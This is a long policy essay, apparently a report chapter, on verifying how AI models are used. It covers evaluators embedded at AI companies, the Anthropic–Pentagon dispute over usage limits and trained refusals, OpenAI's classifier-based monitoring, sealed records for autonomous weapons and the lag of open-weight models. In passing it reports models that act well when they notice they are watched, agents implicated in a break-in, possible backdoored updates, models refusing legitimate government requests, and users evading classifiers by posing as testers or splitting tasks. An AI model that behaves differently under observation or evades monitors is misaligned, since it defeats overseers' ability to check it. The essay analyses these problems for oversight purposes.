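The usefulness of behavioural tests depends on what share of hidden objectives they catch. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If tests would expose it half the time, a clean result reduces the chance to about 2.6%. If the model always recognises a test and behaves well, the chance stays at 5%. Nobody knows what share the tests catch, because nobody can count the objectives they missed, but researchers can estimate it by planting objectives in a model on purpose. In one such exercise, which Seth and Sankarapu cite, teams with tools for examining the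 model's internals did better than a team that was denied access to the data.

Another objection is that evidence from inside a model could be just as misleading, since a probe can give consistent results without measuring the property that matters. To address this, Seth and Sankarapu recommend requiring three different kinds of internal evidence to agree. They say that if trials of this approach fail, regulators should ask developers to prove less.

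Researchers who test models disagree about how bad the problem is. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. The same article quotes an open statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who warns that models increasingly notice when people are watching them, and that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models act when the models believe they are unobserved. Both could be right, since Mallen is describing today's models and Selsam is describing a trend.

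### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually had little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five working days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators much better access. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to embed them in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise on 12 September.

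Anthropic started with Accenture, a consulting firm, which it pays directly. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, so the arrangement seems to fall short of the open letter's conditions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. SecureBio is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

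OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find faults in models during training.

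The terms are narrower than an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

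In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also criticises the lack of access to staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise.

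The limit on interviews matters because a company that picks the interviewees may leave out the people who know about a problem, even without meaning to. In May, the people at OpenAI who noticed the agents' messages were not the leaders responsible for incidents.

Money and access also give companies influence over what evaluators write. California state assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares evaluators to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for a good rating. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic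 has also endorsed. This would reduce the influence companies get from paying evaluators, but evaluators would still need companies to give them access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

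OpenAI disputed this account, saying it was committed to embedding outside evaluators and was finalising contracts with them. It announced four agreements the following month.

The accounts may be compatible. An employee who explains a safety problem to an evaluator may well reveal sensitive information, and the company can consider that a breach of its policy even if the employee considers it the purpose of having evaluators. Judging who is right would require knowing what the employees shared, with whom, and what the company had allowed.

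The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, could make other employees more cautious. A rule that lets staff speak to evaluators only with permission protects trade secrets, but it also gives the company advance warning of what the evaluators may hear. A whistleblower law that protects an employee who reports a danger to a regulator doesn't necessarily protect her if she tells a private evaluator. A contract could name the evaluators whom any employee may contact in confidence and forbid retaliation against those who do.

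### The White House accord and the first audit laws

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It does not specify who pays the evaluators, what they may see or to whom they report.

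California passed two laws the same month. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither settles whether a developer must let evaluators work inside the company. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on that question and on what should count as an adequate audit. Illinois had gone further in July with a law that makes audits mandatory. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act includes a role for verification organizations, and its supporters favour a model in which the government would license these organizations.

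At the beginning of December 2026, evaluators still got most of their access through agreements with the companies they were evaluating. A law could give evaluators more bargaining power. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations that have an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits that are only for show.

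In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over documents and make employees testify under oath, which evaluators cannot do. In November, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Courts usually use these powers long after the event, and only if somebody already knows enough to sue.

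These evaluators and lawsuits focus mainly on developers. A METR team inside the company that trained M might learn a lot about how M behaves and whether the company would notice if M's agents attacked someone, but it would not meet the hospital's clerk. A health regulator would need a right to enter the hospital to question her, and a deployer with enough power or secrecy may be able to refuse entry.

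## Military use on classified networks

When an army runs an AI model on a classified network, the company that supplied the model may be unable to see how soldiers use it. The company also has no power to go to court for the right to inspect that use, as a health regulator can for the right to enter a hospital. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought in public and then in court over whether a supplier in this position can still limit how its model is used.

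### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for these users was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting machines choose and attack targets on their own.

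For a while, the Pentagon accepted these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its head, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. An agency might buy the location records of ten million people and use a model to read them all, which no team of analysts could do.

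In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February, he gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

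Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### A question about the Venezuela raid

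One of the Pentagon's reasons was a question from someone at Anthropic. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive afterwards questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports his conclusion that the question created "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might shut its software off. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Press reports that it submitted to the court said it had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software supplier, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the raid.

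Nobody has published the executive's exact words. Judge Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's records to show whether the question was about Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use and wrote that the contract clearly permitted it. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

The incident shows how little a supplier can do to check on a user it can't observe. Anthropic couldn't see the requests, so it had to ask someone who knew how the military had used Claude. The Pentagon then treated the question as a sign that the company might interfere. A supplier that saw this might decide not to ask next time.

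### What each side could check

Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*. Judge Lin writes that the Pentagon did not dispute that Anthropic can't change the model, shut it down or read what people ask it after handing it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The Pentagon also did not dispute that Claude Gov includes a program that scores how risky each request looks, but that Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. Lin calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

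This was a good defence against the charge that Anthropic might sabotage a military operation, but it was also an admission that Anthropic had no way to find out whether the Pentagon was respecting the two limits. If a unit had used Claude Gov to compile files on American protesters, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak, a lawsuit or a contractor who talked.

In the Pentagon memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war. Government lawyers later dropped the claim that Anthropic might interfere with a running model, and argued instead that it might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

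The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version of a model before anyone uses it in operations, but tests can miss a rare fault. Suppose a new version refuses a legitimate order in one situation out of every 100,000. A test with 10,000 realistic requests would have about a 10% chance of revealing this, yet the model would refuse about ten times in a million uses. If someone deliberately hid a fault that appeared only in real operations, more of the same tests might never find it.

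Judge Lin replied that many suppliers of military software could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the government had no particular reason to suspect Anthropic. This is a convincing argument against singling out one company, but the problem remains because a commander has to rely on whichever model the Pentagon buys.

The Pentagon could verify more than Anthropic could, though. It could test the model, keep using an old version until it trusted the new one, and give its own inspectors access to the requests, while Anthropic had only the Pentagon's promise.

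### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the elected president, Congress and the courts should decide how the military uses AI, not Amodei, whom nobody elected. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. A company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something else, such as helping an ally it dislikes. Other suppliers might have different rules, and officers planning an operation would have to keep track of them all.

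Some people who fear military AI partly agree. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, calls AI companies' usage terms "reverse regulation" because they let private firms dictate how public institutions may use a technology. He considers the terms undemocratic in origin and easily broken, and wants laws to replace them.

The other argument is that a commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If missiles were on their way, there might be only minutes to find someone with the authority to approve it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Joel Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*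 that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Such control creates uncertainty even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

The military also depended on Claude by then. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Jessica Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets for the war in Iran through Palantir's Maven system. Neither of Anthropic's limits ruled this out, as long as people made the decisions.

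The argument from reliability is strong. A supplier that wants limits could partly answer it by stating them precisely in advance and giving up any power to decide cases during an operation. The argument from democracy depends on whether courts and Congress can find out what the military does with AI. Inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies) and some committees of Congress can examine classified programmes, so military use is subject to some outside checks. But these overseers need to know what to look for, and they can rarely tell the public what they find.

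"Lawful" can also mean something unexpected when officials interpret the law in secret. For years, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk with the approval of a secret court. The public learned the details in 2013 because a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked them. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that the law the government relied on had never authorised the programme. Before that ruling, a supplier whose contract allowed all lawful uses would have had no grounds to object.

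### OpenAI's claim to "independently verify"

On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI argues that these limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI controls the safety software around it, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. It says these arrangements let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

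A model that runs only in the cloud stays on servers, where safety software can check each request, and off "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI says this makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio, but a drone with a working connection could send pictures to a server and get back an instruction to fire. To notice this, OpenAI would have to know what happens to the model's answers after they leave the server.

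The classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests, could catch an analyst who openly asked for a list of people at a protest in Ohio. They would do worse with a request to match two tables of phone numbers, because the text may not show the purpose, as with the attackers who posed as security testers. In intelligence work, one office may also prepare the data and another use the results, so a single request could look innocent to anyone who read it.

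Cleared staff could fill some of these gaps, because they can ask an officer what a task is for. How much they learn depends on which projects the military lets them see, since a clearance alone doesn't give anyone access to every secret programme. If they found a violation, they could not simply tell the press or an uncleared colleague. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how many of these employees there are, whether they can read flagged requests, or what happens if they and the Pentagon disagree.

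"Independently" can therefore only mean independently of the Pentagon. If the system works as OpenAI describes it, OpenAI would see much more than Anthropic did. Outsiders can read the contract passages OpenAI has published, but they can't check whether the classifiers are running, what they flag or whether anybody acts on the results. OpenAI also has an interest in reassuring its customers and staff, many of whom objected to the deal. Tillipman thinks the backlash led OpenAI to amend the deal within days.

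### The words of the contract

The published contract prohibits less than OpenAI's red lines do. It allows "all lawful purposes" and prohibits using the model to direct autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That policy, a 2023 Pentagon directive, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. So if Pentagon policy allows a particular autonomous weapon, this clause does too, even though OpenAI's red line rules out any use of its technology to direct such weapons.

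OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the limits would remain even if the government loosened its rules. Tillipman replies that without the full text, outsiders can't tell how that would work.

On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Tillipman is concerned about the word "intentionally". If an analyst asked the model to trace everyone who visited a foreign port, and the answer included the movements of 300 Americans, the Pentagon could say it never intended to watch them. Even a verifier who saw the request and the answer would have to judge what the analyst intended.

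Google's agreement, as The Information and other outlets reported it in April 2026, gives the supplier even less control. It reportedly allows any lawful government purpose and states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Outsiders know these terms only from press reports. If the reports are accurate, Google has agreed to limits similar to OpenAI's while giving the government influence over filters that might detect a violation.

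| Supplier | Limits on use | What the supplier says or reportedly has |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (until March 2026) | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | No view of requests, no control after delivery |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with three red lines that the contract ties partly to existing law and policy | Its own classifiers, cloud-only use, cleared staff |
| Google (press reports) | Any lawful purpose, with a statement of uses that are not intended | No veto, and a duty to help adjust filters |

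OpenAI restated its three limits in July and said it would support legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Why contract remedies come too late

Even if a supplier discovers a violation, it may be able to do little about it. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, calls the American approach "regulation by contract". Private agreements now contain rules on surveillance and lethal force that would normally belong in public law. These rules bind only the signatories, who can change them at any time.

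The government also has powers that an ordinary customer lacks. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. It may win money after months or years, but the surveillance will already have happened. Many of the AI deals reportedly use a more flexible agreement called an "other transaction", to which the usual law on contract disputes doesn't apply, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated.

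OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms, but as Tillipman points out, the forbidden use would already have happened by then. Ending the contract would also cut off every permitted use, so a supplier might hesitate to end it over one violation. Even then, the military might not stop using the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

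When soldiers get the model through another company, the developer may not have a contract with the government that covers their use. For example, Palantir's terms with the Pentagon might differ from its terms with Anthropic. A soldier could then follow the terms that apply to him and still do something the developer had forbidden.

Anthropic's limits were weak by the deterrence inequality, because the chance of detecting a violation was close to zero and the penalty was losing a supplier that the government thought it could replace or compel. OpenAI's arrangement could increase the chance of detection but does little to increase the penalty.

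Tillipman thinks OpenAI's safety software may be the company's most meaningful protection, because it could stop a forbidden use before it happens. But she asks which contract term would take precedence if the software blocked something lawful. In his January memo, Hegseth also told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase that could cover limits in software as well as in contracts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". If he is right, the protection lasts only as long as the Pentagon finds OpenAI's models better than those of a rival with fewer restrictions.

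### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts reviewed his decision. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She read this as covering covert acts, such as planting malicious code, but not open arguments about contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

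The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

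MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports Katsas's finding that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract in this way, he wrote, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The lack of a kill switch did not remove this worry, in his view, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one.

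Lin had given less weight to past refusals. She described how Claude turned down some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. The two judges' views of Anthropic's power are compatible, since a company may be unable to change a model it has delivered but still decide how the next one behaves. They disagree more directly about why the government acted. Katsas found that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term, not because of what it had said in public.

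In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires deception or subversion. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of limits on use. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have the case reheard by the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, for Law360). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,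 Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

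### Trained refusals as "manipulation"

A trained refusal is one of the few limits that could still work on a network the supplier can't see, because it is part of the model. The D.C. Circuit has now held that training such a refusal into a model counts as manipulating it, and that the government may exclude the supplier as a result.

The decision doesn't prohibit trained refusals. A company can keep them for other customers, and the Pentagon can choose to buy a restricted model. OpenAI says it doesn't provide the Pentagon with models without safety training, and the Pentagon signed its contract anyway. But the majority's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI's refusals and classifiers if a future secretary decided they were a risk. According to the National Law Review, the reasoning could even apply to ordinary commercial features. For example, a software company that can cut off customers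 who don't pay could also "deny" its product to the government.

For a buyer, an announced refusal is much less dangerous than a secret one. If Anthropic says that Claude won't select targets on its own, the Pentagon can test this with a thousand requests, find out where the refusals begin, and use something else for those tasks. It can't prepare in the same way for a refusal it doesn't know about. Henderson's reading of the law reflects this difference. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that honestly announces its restrictions gives the government a reason to exclude it, which discourages openness.

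Trained refusals would have been an imperfect substitute for seeing how the military used Claude, since users can get around them by splitting up a task or remove them with further training. The Pentagon's objection also has some merit here, because a model that refuses whatever looks like surveillance of Americans will sometimes refuse legitimate work, such as a search for a missing American pilot.

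### Human control as a software setting

Limits agreed between states are even harder to verify, because no state will let a rival put staff or classifiers in its command centres. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014, and many proposals would require human control over each use of force. Inspectors can count and measure missiles, but whether a weapon is under human control may depend only on a software setting.

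Some air-defence systems, such as the American Patriot, can either wait for an operator to approve each launch or fire automatically at targets that meet certain criteria. The launcher looks the same in both modes. A state could show inspectors a system that waits for approval, then change the setting after they left. The state might have a legitimate reason to keep the automatic mode, since people may be too slow to stop a large missile attack.

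A drone's hardware can give some evidence of whether a person controlled it. A drone without a radio receiver can't receive commands after launch, so no operator could call off its attack, but somebody might have chosen the target beforehand, as with a cruise missile. A receiver shows only that a person could have controlled the drone.

Human control is also a matter of degree. An operator who approves 120 targets an hour has 30 seconds for each. If he always accepts the software's suggestions, the records will show a person approving every strike, even though the software has in effect chosen all the targets. A treaty would have to define human control by things that can be recorded, such as the minimum time an operator spends on each decision and the information on his screen. States could still disagree about whether 30 seconds is enough.

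### Sealed records of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control of weapons without revealing military secrets. Each time a state used a remotely operated weapon, its equipment would record what the operator saw and ordered, and when. The state would keep the record but store a hash of it where nobody could change it, for example with a treaty organization. If somebody later suspected that a machine had carried out an attack on its own, inspectors could ask for that one record and check it against the hash.

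This would let a state prove its innocence without revealing most of its operations. It would also prevent officials from falsely claiming, weeks after an attack killed civilians, that a human had made the decision. It suits war better than many kinds of inspection because nobody would need to enter a base during the fighting.

A hash shows that nobody has changed the record since it was made, but not that the record was true. A state could have software choose the target, then record a soldier pressing a button as if the soldier had chosen it. Faking the record would be harder if the recorder were a sealed device that both sides had examined, connected directly to the sensors and the firing circuit. But the state would then have to let foreigners inspect part of its weapons, which it may consider a greater risk than cheating by its rival.

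The state might also make no record of some attacks. Its enemy can help expose these gaps, since people usually know when they have been bombed. Suppose 5% of a state's attacks have no record, and its rival can independently identify 40 of the attacks and ask for their records. The chance that at least one record is missing is about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), if the attacks without records are no harder to identify than the others. The state could claim that the enemy destroyed the equipment or jammed the connection, and in a war this would sometimes be true. The check would also miss secret attacks that nobody can trace to a particular state.

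Later work has extended the idea without solving these problems. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed methods for inspecting weapons and for checking them continuously. Harack and colleagues proposed neutral centres for checking a data centre's secret records, and these could also be used to check records of attacks. But a drone is harder to check than a data centre because it moves, loses its connection, may not come back, and has no fixed cables for a verifier to tap.

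Sealed records are therefore more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one. A state that expects to win a short war may not care what inspectors learn a year later. Records could still matter in long conflicts, where both sides have reasons to avoid escalation. They could also matter after an accident, when a state may urgently want to convince its rival that it didn't order an attack.

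### The military exclusion in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which will require logs for high-risk uses, doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Article 2, this holds whether a public body or a private company operates the system. The main reasons legislators gave were that member states are responsible for national security and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention also excludes national defence.

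The exclusion depends on purpose, so it ends when somebody uses a military system for another purpose. If an army lends police a program for recognising enemy vehicles, and the police use it to follow protesters' cars, the Act applies to that use. But a regulator would first have to learn that the police had the program, and the logs might exist only on a military network that the regulator has no right to enter.

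## Models that anyone can download and run

Anthropic knew that the Pentagon had Claude, but the developer of a downloadable model may not know who has it. Suppose M has been available only through its developer's servers, where the hospital has an account. The developer then publishes the weights, and someone in the hospital's IT department copies them onto a hospital computer.

### The evidence that disappears

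The developer first loses the link between a request and an account. A website that offers weights may require an email address or nothing, and someone who gets the file from a colleague never visits it.

The outside record of use is lost too. The clerk's forty letters now travel only between her desk and the basement, so no outside company can scan or store them. The hospital may keep its own log, but it can switch that log off. When the French developer Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model, it warned that the safeguards on its own servers don't automatically come with the weights, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Anyone who runs the model has to build replacements, which a hospital with something to hide has no reason to do.

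A developer can't suspend someone's use of a downloaded model, because that person can run it on their own computer without the developer's permission. If somebody discovers a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes the loss of these options as permanent.

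Nobody knows how many copies of a downloadable model exist. A website can count downloads, but someone who downloads a model once may copy it a thousand times or never open the file. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, and anyone can add an altered copy of an existing one.

### The evidence that remains

Some uses leave traces outside the computer that runs the model. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had run on downloaded weights, the break-in would still have left traces at Hugging Face, but no provider would have had transcripts to search, and investigators might never have learned who was behind it. A patient who waits six weeks because of a secret ranking has even less evidence.

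Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies because renting is easier than running a server. These companies have customer accounts and can keep records like any other provider. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosted models, also publishes usage totals. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports that Chinese laboratories' models generated 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026. But OpenRouter's figures for paid use leave out free models and don't separate open-weight models from closed ones. They also can't include models that people run on their own computers.

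Chip purchases are a third kind of evidence. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. That is enough to fill seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, which would cost about $210,000 at $30,000 each. A regulator who looked through the hospital's accounts might notice this, but proposals to verify treaties by counting chips are concerned with thousands of them. Smaller models need much less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best models of a year or less before. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.)

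### How far behind the downloadable models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since 1 January. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day through 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

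That standard is generous. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from the previous November. By score alone, closed models had passed Kimi K2.6 at least five months before its release. When Epoch required an open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Developers of closed models keep some of their best models unreleased.

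AISI tested only cyber abilities, using 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and longer attacks on simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as closed models four months older. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months through most of 2025.

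AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no defenders, so real attacks would be harder. But AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the lag could be slightly shorter than it estimated.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, and put it about eight months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

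| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined score on many tests | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber abilities of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

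Individual tests can give a very different impression. CAISI reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Leading US models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. But Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark, almost as many as the 56 by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was only about four months older. Anthropic ran that comparison and sells a competing product, so it has an interest in the result, though it also had an interest in showing that its own model was far ahead.

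### How long a provider's monitoring remains useful

Suppose a closed model released in April is the first that can break into a typical hospital's network. At first, an attacker who wants this ability has to send requests to the model's provider, whose classifiers may catch him. If open models lag by four to seven months, he can download a comparable one between August and November. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare.

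Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

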